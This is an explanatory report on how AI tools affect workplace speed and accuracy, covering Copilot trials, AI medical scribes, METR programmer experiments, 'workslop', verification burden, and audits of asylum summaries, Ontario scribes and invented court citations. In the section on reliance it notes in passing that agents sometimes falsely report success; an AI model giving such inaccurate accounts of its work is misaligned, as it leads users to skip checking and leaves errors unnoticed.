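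The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is unusually relevant because it included observations of both summarising and spreadsheet work. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. The department gave licences to 1,000 staff from October to December 2024. About 70% had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random.

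In early 2025, researchers watched 11 people do realistic tasks with invented material. Six analysed a dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide, three with Copilot and three without. The other five summarised the similarities and differences between two reports and wrote a short email about them, three with Copilot and two without. Those without Copilot were colleagues in similar roles and grades. A second analyst scored the work without knowing who had used Copilot.

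| Task | Accuracy out of 5: with / without Copilot | Quality out of 5: with / without Copilot | Minutes and seconds: with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 10:47 / 18:30 |
| Summarising reports | 4.0 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 |

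Copilot users summarised the reports more accurately and in less than a third of the time. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. They made the slide almost eight minutes faster, but it was much less accurate. Some of its errors may have come from the Excel analysis, because the slide presented those results.

The times run from the start of the task to the final output, so they include any checking by participants but not the time a colleague would need to find and fix the remaining errors. With two or three people per group, one slow reader or weak Excel user could change an average substantially. Three whole-number scores cannot average 1.5, as some reported here do, so the analyst must have given half marks or scored only some of the work. The department advises treating these results with caution.

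The department's larger source was a one-week diary that 300 licence holders completed, 82% of them volunteers. They recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot, with the time each task took and an estimate of how long it would have taken without it. On average, they reported saving two hours per data analysis task. The department then counted as a loss all the time spent on output that nobody used and on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. This reduced the saving on data analysis to 0.6 hours. The saving on presentations fell from 0.8 hours to zero, while drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours. The adjustment may be too harsh, since an extra task can be worth doing.

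The department says the observed sessions and the diaries show similar trends, which is true of summaries and emails but not of Excel, where the diaries show a saving and the sessions show a loss.

In the diary, 22% of respondents said Copilot had presented false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said it had not. Most of the others were unsure or did not answer. Checking took less time than usual for 51% of emails, but more time for 30% of presentations. Some users told interviewers that they did not always check output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. The evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, although it collected little data on this.

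### Savings estimated by users

The department's pilot was part of a larger trial, in which 20,000 government employees used Copilot in late 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year.

The figure for average daily time saved comes from a survey with 7,115 responses. Respondents chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the researchers averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Respondents had to decide whether to subtract the time they spent checking. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody graded the quality of the work.

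People who used Copilot a lot may have been more likely to respond. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. On the pessimistic assumption that everyone who did not respond saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 would fall to about nine minutes a day.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by also surveying staff without Copilot. It compared answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. But staff had volunteered or been nominated for licences, and nothing was measured before the trial. People also again judged their own time and quality,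 and comparing them with non-users cannot correct for users who overestimate how much the tool helps them.

### A randomised Copilot trial in 66 companies

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Microsoft researchers and a Harvard economist used activity logs rather than self-reports to track 7,137 employees of 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024 (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). A randomly selected half received Copilot. The rest kept their existing software, though some obtained Copilot anyway, and either group could use other AI tools.

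The logs show these changes, per week unless stated otherwise:

| Outcome | Average before the trial | Effect of being given Copilot | Effect of using it in at least half the weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time from creating to completing a shared document | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |
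| Time from creating to completing a document written alone | 158 hours | No clear change | No clear change |

The effect of being given Copilot is smaller because many people hardly used it. In the last two months, only about 37% used it in any given week. The larger effect is an estimate for people who became regular users because they received a licence. The document times count all elapsed hours, including nights and weekends.

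Copilot users replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they did not save time simply by answering fewer. But the researchers could not see the content of any work, so they could not tell whether a summary had left out a request or a reply contained a mistake. The measure of email time includes checking done in Outlook but may miss time spent reading summaries in Copilot's separate chat. This trial provides much better evidence of a tool's effect on how people spent their time than the government surveys do, but it provides none about accuracy.

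### Medical notes

Several hospitals have run randomised trials of AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to edit. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025.

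The AI scribe Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group. Another scribe, DAX, had no significant effect. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, a difference of 23 seconds. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the averages include notes written without Nabla, and those notes were unaffected, Nabla saved about 78 seconds on each note written with it.

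Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both AI scribes, most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns. These reports were users' impressions. The trial did not blindly compare notes written with and without AI, so it cannot show whether finished notes written with AI contained more errors. It recorded one mild safety incident.

A trial led from the University of Wisconsin found a larger saving. It randomly assigned 66 clinicians, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually receives the tool and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a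 day, with no loss of note quality. The software's maker provided no funding, according to Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Studies without random assignment have also found small savings. One, described in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), matched DAX users with similar colleagues. Documentation time fell by about 46 seconds per patient, but users spent more time on records after hours, so some of the work may only have been postponed. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty, and its combined estimate is compatible with no saving.

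*One note in three* (2026) examined 565 draft notes that three commercial AI scribes produced from 142 recorded or scripted consultations, and found that 31.3% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error. Two AI models confirmed the errors, after being told to reject any they could reasonably dispute. The errors often concerned allergies and medication. Some notes of telephone consultations presented what the patient had said as the findings of a physical examination. The study did not include notes written by people, and it assessed the drafts before any clinician had corrected them.

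### Consultants and a misleading task

The best-known demonstration that AI can make people faster and less accurate is a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI were 25% faster and their work scored at least 30% higher for quality. The researchers also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that they knew GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo gives these results for it:

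| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The times include any checking the consultants did. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to correct. Correcting wrong advice to a client would probably take longer. The group given guidance on prompting was the fastest and the least accurate. The guidance may have made them trust the model more, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

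Because the researchers chose the task to mislead the model, the drop in accuracy is not an estimate of the effect in ordinary consulting. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, which would fail on different tasks. The study remains relevant mainly because the consultants could not easily tell which tasks the model could handle.

### How time savings can coexist with frequent errors

Whether a tool saves time depends more on how long its drafts take to check and correct than on how often they are wrong. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to write a note. An AI scribe drafts it immediately, but a third of its drafts contain an error. The doctor takes four minutes to check each draft, finds 90% of the errors and needs two minutes to correct each one. The doctor then spends an average of 4.6 minutes per note, less than half the original time, and about 3% of the finished notes contain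 an error. The doctor can check the drafts this quickly because they remember the conversation with the patient.

Suppose an analyst needs an hour to build a spreadsheet, and a tool gets 99% of its spreadsheets right. If checking one by tracing every formula back to the source data takes 70 minutes, the tool saves time only if the analyst skips some of the checking.

Lijo calculates how much checking is worthwhile if the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking, but by less and less. Checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error is above

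k / (c − r)

where k is the average time needed to find an error, c is the cost of missing it and r is the time needed to correct it. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%. With a model that makes an error in 10% of drafts, the employee should check each draft for about 12 minutes. If a better model reduces this to 1%, less than a minute is enough. But in both cases, about 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error. Until a model is good enough to use without checking, improvements therefore save time without making the finished work more accurate. This assumes that employees know the error rate and respond to it sensibly, which the consultants evidently could not do.

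AI can also improve work while slowing people down. Lijo cites a 2025 study by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians using AI spent about two minutes longer on each case but scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. But in an early-2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, and their work showed no sign of higher quality.

Accurate drafts can also waste time if nobody knows they are accurate. In another part of Lijo's experiment, a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 20 briefs and Sonnet reviewed them without information about how reliable Haiku was. Sonnet checked every figure and changed nothing. Together, the two models took 3.2 times as long as Sonnet took to write the briefs alone, also without errors. At the costs stated in the instructions, it would have been reasonable to stop reviewing Haiku's work on this kind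 of brief only after someone had checked about 67 drafts and found no errors.

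## How people judge AI work compared with measured results

In the UK government's trials of Copilot, most of the reported time savings were users' own estimates. To check such estimates, researchers have to compare them with recorded working times, with and without AI. METR did this in 2025 and found that experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Programmers who believed they were faster

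Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

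| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small. Even a 2% slowdown, though, is far from the roughly 20% saving the programmers believed they had made.

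The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also recorded their own time on each task. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may have made it feel faster.

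Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to all programming. The programmers in their study knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large, with many unwritten conventions that the AI did not follow. Becker and colleagues cite a 56% speed-up from AI in an earlier experiment, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which 95 freelancers worked on a small standard task.

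### Why the follow-up was inconclusive

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero effect.

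METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time.

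AI probably helped most with the missing people and tasks, so METR thinks the true saving is likely to be larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, estimates about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a large saving. The first experiment may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

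The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. The follow-up does not show whether programmers now judge their own speed more accurately, and their estimates have risen sharply. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

The same people gave much lower figures for how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times across the three versions of the question. Speed and value differ because AI may quickly produce something nobody would otherwise have bothered to make, such as an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset.

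METR doubts even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to respond. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 experiment may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

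### Polished work that colleagues have to redo

One person may save time by using AI while another deals with the errors. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, define "workslop" as AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Examples include polished slides with no argument and summaries too short to be useful.

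The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. In BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% of respondents say they received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder.

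These figures depend on people recognising AI output. A recipient may blame AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote without it, and may not notice that AI wrote a good one. The survey therefore can't show what share of AI-assisted work is poor, or whether people pass on more poor work than they did before AI. Respondents also had to remember how long each problem took to fix.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff. But $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to more than $22 million a year, so the monthly figure seems to apply only to the 40% who received workslop. Averaged across all staff, it would be about $74. BetterUp uses the survey to advertise its own training platform, which gives it a reason to make the problem look large.

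Some later reports present the same Stanford survey as new evidence. In November 2026, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* that a "recent survey" from Stanford had found that most workers who were forced to use AI were producing low-effort busywork. Wilkins links to another Futurism report, which is about the 1,150 workers surveyed in 2025. Even if 40% of workers receive workslop in a month, most AI users may not be producing it, since one careless person can send it to many colleagues.

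Surveys by software companies are weak evidence for the same reasons. In one by Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, 85% of employees said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. They also said they lost 40% of that time to correcting and checking its output, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI 'brain fry' shows the hidden cost of workplace automation*. If both figures are right, someone who saved five hours would keep three. But employees who estimate both numbers from memory can get both wrong, and the programmers in METR's experiment got even a single estimate wrong.

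### What checking costs

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort it takes people to decide whether AI output is accurate and suitable. Her article *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association, links the term to a 2026 information-systems conference paper. People remain responsible for all of the work even when AI does part of it.

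Checking a draft is harder to do well than writing one. Writers usually know when a draft is good enough, but a checker does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. Any correction also needs checking, and if there is no error, the time can feel wasted. Feigh also cites an analysis of 86 studies showing that people remember material they have produced much better than material they have only read. A manager who wrote a report can often spot a wrong figure from memory, but one who only read an AI draft may have to look it up.

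Feigh says that the evidence does not establish a universal "tax" on AI work. The headline of Wilkins's article about Feigh's piece goes much further, claiming that errors are "erasing" any productivity gains. Feigh overstates one result, writing that METR's programmers took longer "when a verification step was included". METR varied whether the programmers could use AI, not whether they checked its work. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. In the 119-minute example, that is about 11 minutes. Without that work, the task would still take about 108 minutes, compared with 100 minutes without AI.

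Systems with almost the same accuracy can also need different amounts of checking. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as a cost that companies should measure before they deploy an agent. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), *READY or Not* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To raise both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

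If reviewing AI content is tedious, the best reviewers may leave. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *'Like drinking from a firehose'* that less experienced replacements may trust the content more and approve it faster. The company would then record quicker reviews while more errors got through.

### Why people miss errors in work that looks right

People tend to find text more credible when it is easy to read, according to research that Feigh cites. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is correct, so a reader who judges a summary by its style learns little about its accuracy.

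Software can also look right despite having defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each supervised an AI coding agent on six tasks. The agent's work had an obvious defect in two tasks, a hidden defect in two and no defect in two. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that they were confident even when they missed a defect because they ran general checks instead of tests that could have revealed it. An office worker makes a similar mistake by checking that a spreadsheet opens and its totals look plausible, without testing whether the totals update.

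People who rated themselves as better at the programming language supervised the agent better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. Frequent use of agents may not teach people to find the agents' mistakes, because people rarely learn about the ones they missed.

A summary can also change a decision through what it emphasises. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment with reviews of electronic products. People who read the original reviews said they would buy the product in 52% of cases, compared with 84% for those who read positive AI summaries. The summaries had also shifted the tone of the reviews, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fluent writing, but it does show that readers did not correct for the shift.

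A long run of correct output makes people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of differing quality. According to the newsletter Merca2.0, those with the better AI put in less effort, followed its recommendations without question and missed exceptional candidates. Those with the weaker AI stayed alert and improved at the task. The experiment compared people with different tools, so it did not track how one person's trust grows. Feigh cites research closer to this question, in which people using usually reliable automation gradually became less vigilant. Airport security staff similarly miss unusual threats more often than common ones.

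When reviewers check a better model's work less carefully, the finished work may contain fewer errors or more. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of drafts and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, leaving errors in 2% of drafts. If a better model makes an error in 1% of drafts, errors remain in at most 1%, even if the reviewer stops checking. But if the better model's error rate is 4% and the reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors, 3% of the finished drafts contain one, which is more than with the original model.

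Checking less can also be sensible when errors do little harm. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer's lighter checking would have been worthwhile if a missed error had wasted less than about 95 minutes instead of ten hours.

In a global survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (described in Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*). That figure does not show how often they did so or whether the task was important. When an agent falsely reports success, the failure is especially likely to go unnoticed, because the report gives the user a reason not to check.

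### Memories that change to match a summary

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how well people can check a summary of an event they saw. They used two nearly identical 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. One clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual summaries of at least 300 words. Each model summarised each video clip five times. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians.

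Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's new leaderboard, but that evidently did not predict how well it would summarise a video. However, the video test used only two clips, two models and one prompt, so it does not give a general error rate for video summaries, and it provides little evidence of how often models leave the main point out of a written report.

The second part of the study measured the effect on memory. The participants, 331 people in all, watched one of the clips and read a summary 24 to 48 hours later. For some, the summary named the wrong sign. After excluding three people who failed attention checks, the researchers compared how many remembered the sign correctly:

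| Summary | Correct answers about the sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |

Guessing between the two signs would give about 50%. Participants remembered at least some of the video, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or night. Part of the 39-point difference may exist because the accurate summaries reminded people of the right sign, so the difference may overstate the harm.

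The researchers created the misleading summaries by editing AI-written ones, so that they could control the error. The experiment shows how one plausible wrong detail can affect memory, but not whether leaving out the collision would make people forget it. Psychologists have found the same effect with misleading text since the 1970s. Telling participants that an AI had written the summary did not protect them, and neither did low trust in AI, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

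Comparing AI notes with one's own memory is one of the most convenient ways to check them, but it is less reliable when reading the notes can change what a person remembers. A doctor who edits a note straight after a consultation can compare it with a fresh memory. But a manager who reads the AI minutes of a meeting two days later may remember the deadline in the minutes instead of the one the team agreed. Writing down the main decisions before reading the minutes would give the manager a record to check them against.

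Clear, accurate summaries can help people learn. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested people's knowledge of historical events after they read about them. Those who read AI summaries recalled more facts than those who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles.

### When people trust AI too little

People can also underestimate AI. Feigh cites a 2026 study which found that people tend to see an agent as either capable or incapable. That view does not suit models that can prove new theorems but fail at routine office tasks. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a quotation may stop using it for jobs it does well, such as putting addresses into a standard format.

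Judging AI by an old version has a similar effect. Feigh's November 2026 article cites METR's 2025 slowdown result but not the follow-up METR had published nine months earlier. A participant in the first experiment had warned that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

Evidence is mixed on whether people rate work lower because they know AI produced it. People who consider themselves highly competent may disregard AI suggestions even when following them would improve their results. About half the respondents in the workslop survey considered colleagues who had sent it less creative, capable or reliable, according to Fortune (2025). They were reacting to work they already considered bad, but such reactions give people a reason to hide their use of AI. However, the Spanish physicians who knew which discharge reports came from GPT-4.1 still rated them above the hospital doctors'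 reports. In the experiments by Karell and colleagues, knowing that AI had written a summary did not reduce how much people learned from it.

The same group of people can trust AI both too much and too little. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or a statement was true. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, with reasons for each, in random order. The table shows how often the most common answer among three people was right. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from others in the paper.

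| Questions | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet was right when tested alone | About 76% | About 84% |
| Sonnet was wrong when tested alone | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people correctly answered more of the questions that Sonnet could answer but corrected far fewer of its mistakes, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. They still got wrong about 16% of the questions that Sonnet had answered correctly by itself. Their overall score was slightly lower than the 65.3% Sonnet scored alone.

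The comparison is not a randomised test of the suggestions. When tested alone, Sonnet could also search for information on two of the eight sets of questions, but the version that made the suggestions could not, so some of the lost accuracy may come from worse suggestions rather than misplaced trust. But *READY or Not* cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI also did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

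Offering people alternative answers did not stop them from choosing wrong ones. Sonnet suggested answers to a set of questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. When its preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion chose the right one.

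## Audits and recorded failures of systems in use

Many organisations already rely on AI for everyday paperwork. Evidence about its errors in this work comes partly from audits and partly from court rulings, complaints and news reports about errors somebody noticed. Of these sources, only audits can give an error rate, because they examine a known number of outputs.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

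The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise interviews with people claiming asylum. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than colleagues without it, a saving of 32%. The quality of decisions was similar in both groups.

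But technical specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. The speed and quality results therefore cover only summaries that passed this check, and the 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time. Decision-makers also logged their own times.

After the first trial, 23% of the 26 users who answered a survey, or about six people, said they were not fully confident in the summaries. A later ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, lists this figure and the 9% under the heading "Error Rates", although the 23% measures users' confidence, not errors.

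The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o through a Microsoft service, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended, gathered its evidence from parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that no published government document names the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the tool's results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

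Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22%). The other 19 may have been flagged without failing. Specialists then reviewed 56 of the failed or flagged summaries again and failed 30 (15% of the 203). This second review could clear summaries that had failed, but it did not cover the 139 that had passed, so it could not catch errors in those.

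Illingworth quotes the Home Office's definition of a failure, under which a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, which concerns factual accuracy. They also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not fail it. A summary could therefore omit an arrest central to someone's claim and still pass, unless the specialist decided that the omission made it useless for getting to know the case.

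The Open Rights Group considers both 22% and 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the margin of error would put the first figure between about 16% and 28%, and the second between about 10% and 20%. The pilot figure is also uncertain, and the two checks used different standards, so the evidence that the summaries got worse is weak. But there is no sign that they improved, even though the later check was more lenient about omissions.

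The group also objects that 203 summaries are only about 0.3% of the cases in those months. That percentage is based on an estimate of about 70,000 cases, taken from the average monthly caseload, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. For estimating an error rate, the size of a random sample matters much more than its share of the total. But 203 summaries are too few to find rare errors reliably. If one summary in 500 contained a particular error, a sample of this size would miss it about two times in three. Checking so few also doesn't protect the people whose summaries are left out of the sample.

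This leaves most of the checking to the decision-makers. They must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, so tracing a suspicious sentence could take a long time. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead of the transcript. That may be too strong, since pilot users described the summary as a refresher, which could have saved them a second reading of the transcript. The evaluation did not measure how much of each transcript people read.

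Claimants are best placed to notice a mistake. They can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI.

It is also unclear whether the tool has made the asylum system faster. The Open Rights Group found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases may have changed too, so the tool may not be the cause.

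The Home Office plans no independent audit. In June 2026, the UK's information regulator ruled that the department could withhold information about the pilot evaluation (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

### Medical notes in Ontario

Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency of the Canadian province of Ontario, tested AI medical scribes on two simulated consultations and approved 20 vendors. The Auditor General of Ontario's audit report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), says evaluators had noticed incorrect, invented or missing information in notes from most of these vendors' scribes. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 had some problem.

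Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine made up information. Seventeen (85%) missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The share of notes missing such details could be lower, because each scribe was tested twice. A scribe that missed them in 61% of notes would have about an 85% chance of missing them at least once in two tests. All the scribes also worked from the same two conversations, so one difficult passage could have led to errors by many of them.

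The evaluators found the errors during the test, but the agency approved the products anyway. It also approved 11 vendors that had supplied no outside audit report or security certification, and five that had not submitted the required risk and privacy assessments. The auditor warned that the way the agency weighted its criteria could lead it to choose inaccurate tools, according to CP24 (2026).

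The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors make the final decisions. However, the software did not have to ask doctors to confirm that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended requiring this, and the government says it has acted on some of the audit's recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). Confirmation would make clear who is responsible for the note, but a doctor who trusts the scribe too much could confirm it without reading carefully.

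An error can be hard to notice even for someone who reads the note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Because the clinician did mention the splint, a check that only looked for invented treatments would miss the mistake.

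In England, the patient watchdog Healthwatch found that AI scribes got the names of drugs and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use there and that none is regulated as a medical device.

### Invented cases in court filings

The largest collection of known errors comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about filings with material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. The database also includes some decisions involving alleged but unconfirmed use of AI. It does not try to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

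The database contained 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). The cases involve both lawyers and people representing themselves.

An error enters the database only if someone files a document without checking it properly, the judge or the other side notices the problem, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. Invented cases are fairly easy to expose because a search for them finds nothing. Someone has to read the judgment to notice that a filing misstates what the court decided in a real case, so the database probably underrepresents these errors.

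In one English case, described by the law firm Slaughter and May, a solicitor's grounds for challenging a public decision cited cases that did not exist. The court suspected that the solicitor had used ChatGPT and referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator. It called AI tools "a step forward in legal practice" when lawyers use them properly, but stressed that lawyers must still supervise and verify the work. One US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

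### A consultancy report and false news alerts

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication because he recognised that a book attributed to a colleague was not real.

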